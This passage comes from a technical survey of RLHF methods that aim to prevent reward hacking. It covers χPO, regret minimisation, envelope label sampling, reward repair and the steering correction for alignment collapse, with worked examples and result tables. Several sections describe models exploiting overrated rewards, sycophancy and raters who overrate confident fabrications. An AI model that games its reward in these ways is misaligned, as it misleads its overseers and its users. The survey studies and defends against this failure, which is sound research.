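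To show how χPO differs from DPO, Huang and colleagues construct a problem with one common response of true reward 0.5 and two very rare ones, one excellent and one worthless. With constant probability, n comparisons include neither rare response, and the fitted reward may then swap their scores. With β = 1/(2 log n), DPO gives the worthless response about half the time, while χPO's loss relative to the common response is only of order 1/√n. A larger β would also fix DPO in this problem, since β = 1/log n reduces its loss to about 1/√n. In a more elaborate construction in the paper, DPO fails for every β. Adding a supervised loss to DPO, as RPO does, also fails there because the policy class is not convex.

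The experiment used a model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as judge. The table gives win rates against a baseline:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting (first row), χPO and DPO are within sampling error of each other. χPO degrades much less when the penalty is too weak or training runs too long. Part of this is expected, because the same β gives a stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO.

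When preferences need not come from any reward, data that cover the best policy well are not enough to guarantee good performance. Huang and colleagues construct two problems of this kind, with such data, and show that every algorithm does badly on at least one of them, however many comparisons it uses.

### Minimising regret instead of maximising the worst case

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, judge a policy by how much better some other policy might have done, whereas pessimistic methods judge it by how little reward it might earn. For each prompt, they treat a reward vector as plausible if its total absolute difference from the proxy is at most δ.

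Both questions have short answers for a single prompt. To minimise a policy's value, an adversary spends the whole budget δ on lowering the reward of the policy's most likely response. The worst-case value is therefore the average proxy reward minus δ · max π(y). To maximise regret, the adversary raises the reward of one response y by δ. The best alternative policy always gives y and gains δ, while the chosen policy gains only δπ(y). The worst-case regret is thus

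max over y of [r̂(y) + δ · (1 − π(y))] − E_π[r̂].

The worst-case value criterion penalises concentration on any response. The regret criterion penalises low probability on responses with high proxy rewards, so it keeps more of the proxy's ranking. In the three-response example, the total error is 1.2, and with δ = 1.2 the best policy by worst-case value is uniform, giving each response with probability 1/3. The regret-minimising policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.11, 0.36 and 0.53. If the proxy were right, the regret-minimising policy would earn 0.87 and the uniform policy 0.77. Under the example's true reward, they earn 0.42 and 0.50. Minimising regret does worse here because the response with the highest proxy reward is actually the worst. Both policies earn less than the reference policy's 0.54, and neither calculation uses the reference policy.

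If the true reward lies outside the plausible set, the regret bound grows by at most the reward's distance from the set. This is a mild failure, but δ is a sum over all possible responses, so small errors on enough of them would exceed any reasonable budget.

The exact solution also requires a list of all responses, so the tested algorithm uses a bonus in GRPO training instead. The gradient of the worst-case regret adds δ to the reward of the response with the highest r̂(y) − δπ(y), and the algorithm approximates this maximum from sampled responses. It also adjusts δ as the policy drifts during training. Its highest gold reward during training was 1.43, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for the worst-case-value method. Developers without a gold reward would not know when training had reached this peak and should stop.

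### Choosing which responses to label

New labels can remove an error that was not visible in the existing data. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) consider developers who have a cheap judge, such as a language model, and can collect expert labels for up to n responses. The developers use these labels to correct the judge, then train once against the corrected judge r̂.

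Their regret bound starts from the earlier exact formula for the penalised loss, which averages the error's variance over the policies that are optimal for mixtures of r̂ and r. If the labelled responses come from a distribution q, the variance under each of these policies is at most the variance under q times the largest probability ratio, so

loss ≤ (1/(2β)) · (largest ratio of any such policy to q) · Var_q(r̂ − r).

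With β = 0.1 in the three-response example, the ratio is 35 if q is the reference policy and 2.8 if q is uniform over the responses. For the same remaining error under q, the permitted loss is therefore about a thirteenth as large when q is uniform.

The policies in the bound depend on the unknown true reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore assume that both r and r̂ lie in a ball around the judge's original scores. For each response, they take the highest probability it could have under any reward in the ball, then normalise these values to sum to one. This "envelope" minimises the worst-case ratio. One can sample from it by drawing responses from a policy trained on the original judge and rejecting some of the likelier ones.

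Labelling budgets can be compared in a setting with one good response and K bad ones. The base model gives a bad response with total probability p, the judge overrates every bad response, and each label corrects the judge's score only for the labelled response. When K = 100, p = 0.01, β = 0.1 and the judge scores bad responses 1 above the good one, the theorem shows that even after 7,100 labels on base-model responses, the trained model still gives bad responses at least 96% of the time, with 95% confidence. About 1,540 envelope labels are enough to correct every bad response with the same confidence.

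Much of this gain comes from labelling the judge-trained policy's responses. In the same example, a similar calculation shows that 760 such labels are enough. For long texts, the two distributions may barely differ, because rejection affects only responses whose probability is not far below e^(−S/β), where S is the range of errors the ball allows. A text of 100 tokens usually has a much lower probability.

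Correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking on a clinical note-writing task and a controlled test of sycophancy, but correcting it with base-model samples did not. These corrections could generalise, for example by rewriting the judge's rubric, unlike those in the stylised model. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually cannot verify the ball assumption. If the assumption fails, the regret bound still holds with the actual ratio, but envelope samples may no longer be the best ones to label.

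### Repairing a reward that someone wrote down

In many control problems, people write the reward by hand and get most of it right. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes Preference-Based Reward Repair, which keeps this proxy reward and learns a correction g to add to it. Each round, the method trains a policy on the corrected reward, then asks raters to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy. The raters therefore see the exploits that the trained policy uses.

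When the proxy misranks two behaviours, the rater's comparison does not show which of their rewards is wrong. If a rater prefers B to C in the running example, either raising B's reward or lowering C's would fix the ranking. The method's loss penalises changes to the preferred behaviour's reward, so it lowers C's. This suits proxies whose errors are rewards that are too high. A second penalty discourages changes wherever the proxy already ranks a pair as the rater does. It would tend to leave B's reward at 0.8 instead of 1, because the proxy already ranks B above A. Both penalties fade over the rounds so that later data can correct other kinds of error.

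The regret theorem applies only to a variant for small environments in which the true return is a weighted sum of known features. When comparing the usual pair of policies would give too little information, this variant compares two policies that might still be optimal and differ as much as possible. Its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The rate is the same, up to constants, as that of an earlier method that learns the whole reward from preferences, so the theorem does not prove that starting from a good proxy reduces the number of labels needed.

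The evidence that the method needs fewer preferences comes from experiments on environments that Pan and co-authors published in 2022 to study reward hacking. The tested method, which uses a neural network for the correction, matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, and reached good policies with substantially fewer preferences. A Bradley-Terry model with the true reward generated the preferences, so the experiments did not include raters who share a bias.

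### When the policy chooses its own training data

Large RLHF projects often repeat the whole cycle. They train a policy, collect comparisons of its responses, refit the reward model and train again. The policy then affects the reward it will later receive. Several researchers describe this as a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains another:

maximise J(r_φ*, π_θ) over θ, where φ* minimises L(θ, φ).

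Here θ are the policy's parameters, φ the reward model's, and L the reward model's average loss on responses from π_θ.

Ordinary training holds φ fixed while it updates θ, which leaves out part of the gradient. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, derive the missing part and call it the steering term. It arises because a change in θ changes the data, which changes φ*, which changes the policy's score. They show that the steering term acts like an addition to each response's reward.

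Suppose raters report numerical scores, and the true rewards of B and C are 1 and 0, but the reward model cannot distinguish them. If the policy gives B and C in the ratio 9 to 1, refitting scores both at 0.9. Giving B more often would raise this shared score and giving C more often would lower it, so the steering term is +0.1 for B and −0.9 for C. Adding it to the shared score restores the true rewards. More generally, when least squares fits a reward model that has a free constant and no regularisation, the fitted and true rewards have the same average over the policy's own responses, so maximising the full bilevel objective is the same as maximising the true penalised reward. Comparisons do not determine the constant, so this argument does not apply to them directly.

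Without the steering term, the policy can keep moving to responses that the reward model overrates. By the time refitting corrects those scores, the policy has moved to other overrated responses. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure alignment collapse.

The derivation assumes that L is strongly convex in φ, so the refitted reward is unique and changes smoothly with the policy. In their own neural-network experiment, strong convexity failed at all 81 points they checked. Other theorems also have demanding requirements. According to Gauthier and colleagues, a 2024 algorithm by Shen and co-authors was the first penalty-based method with a convergence proof for bilevel reinforcement learning, and it must solve the inner problem almost to convergence at every outer step. Some of this work also reverses the roles, putting the reward model in the outer problem and the policy in the inner one.

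Convergence is easier to prove when data come from a policy chosen to expose errors rather than to earn reward. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) train a simulator through a game in which one player picks the policy whose predicted value is furthest from its real value, and the other improves the simulator. They prove that their data-selection procedure converges to a saddle point, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, and propose the same approach for reward hacking in RLHF.

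Gauthier and colleagues instead add an approximate steering term to ordinary training. For numerical scores, the term is the amount by which the reward model underrates a response, times the squared length of the reward's gradient, so it lowers the reward for overrated responses. Computing it exactly requires the true reward. A version that doesn't require the true reward uses the change in a response's score at the last refit, assuming that a score that has just fallen is probably still too high.

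In a simulation with a small reward network, ordinary iterated training stayed far from the optimum, while training with a version of the correction that used the true reward reached it. Two simpler remedies also worked. A larger reward network largely eliminated the collapse, and keeping all past data brought ordinary training close to the optimum.

They also trained a language model with 1 billion parameters for 500 steps. Qwen3.5-9B judged the results on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions:

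| Correction | Wins over ordinary training | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Uses changes in the reward model | 242 | 201 | 374 |

The second version is the fairer comparison, because the first had information about each candidate response that ordinary training lacked. Its advantage is modest and was measured in one training run per method. The "true" reward in training was only a measure of how predictable the text was to another language model. A gain in truthfulness does not show that the correction raised the reward the theory is about.

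### Costs, and errors that raters share

The methods differ in what they need to know about the true reward and in what they add to the work of training:

| Method | Assumption about the true reward | What the theorem covers | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | In a convex-like reward class | Loss of order 1/√n against well-covered policies | A supervised loss term |
| χPO | Its penalised optimum is in the policy class | Loss of order 1/√n against well-covered policies | Tuning β |
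| Regret minimisation | Within δ of the proxy on every prompt | Worst-case regret with all responses listed | Setting δ |
| Envelope sampling | In a ball around the judge | Worst-case coverage by the labels | Expert labels and a second training run |
| Reward repair | Return linear in known features | Total regret in small environments | New comparisons and a new policy each round |
| Steering correction | Fitting loss strongly convex | The full gradient, but not convergence | Repeated refitting, and true rewards for the stronger version |

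The methods that rely on labels measure success by the reward inferred from those labels. If raters all overrate confident fabrications, adding labels makes the learned reward match that error more precisely. Envelope sampling and reward repair would find the fabrications and confirm their high scores, as would iterated RLHF at every refit. RPO's supervised term would train the policy to imitate the fabrications that raters preferred.

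The theory behind RPO and χPO sets β in proportion to 1/√n, which removes protection as data accumulate. This makes sense if sampling noise is the only source of error. Suppose raters in the three-response example value C at 1.5 instead of 0, and the reward model learns these values exactly. With a pure χ² penalty and β = 0.0225, the optimal policy produces B 80% of the time and C 20%, for a true reward of 0.8. Once β falls below 0.0025, the optimal policy always produces C, and the true reward is 0.

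The bound 2ε√D* holds whatever the source of the error, so developers could keep β high enough to cover the shared error as well as the noise. To do this, they would need to estimate the size of the shared error, which they cannot do from the same raters' comparisons. Regret minimisation needs the same estimate, because δ must be large enough to include the raters' error. Expert review of a sample could provide it if the experts do not share the raters' bias.
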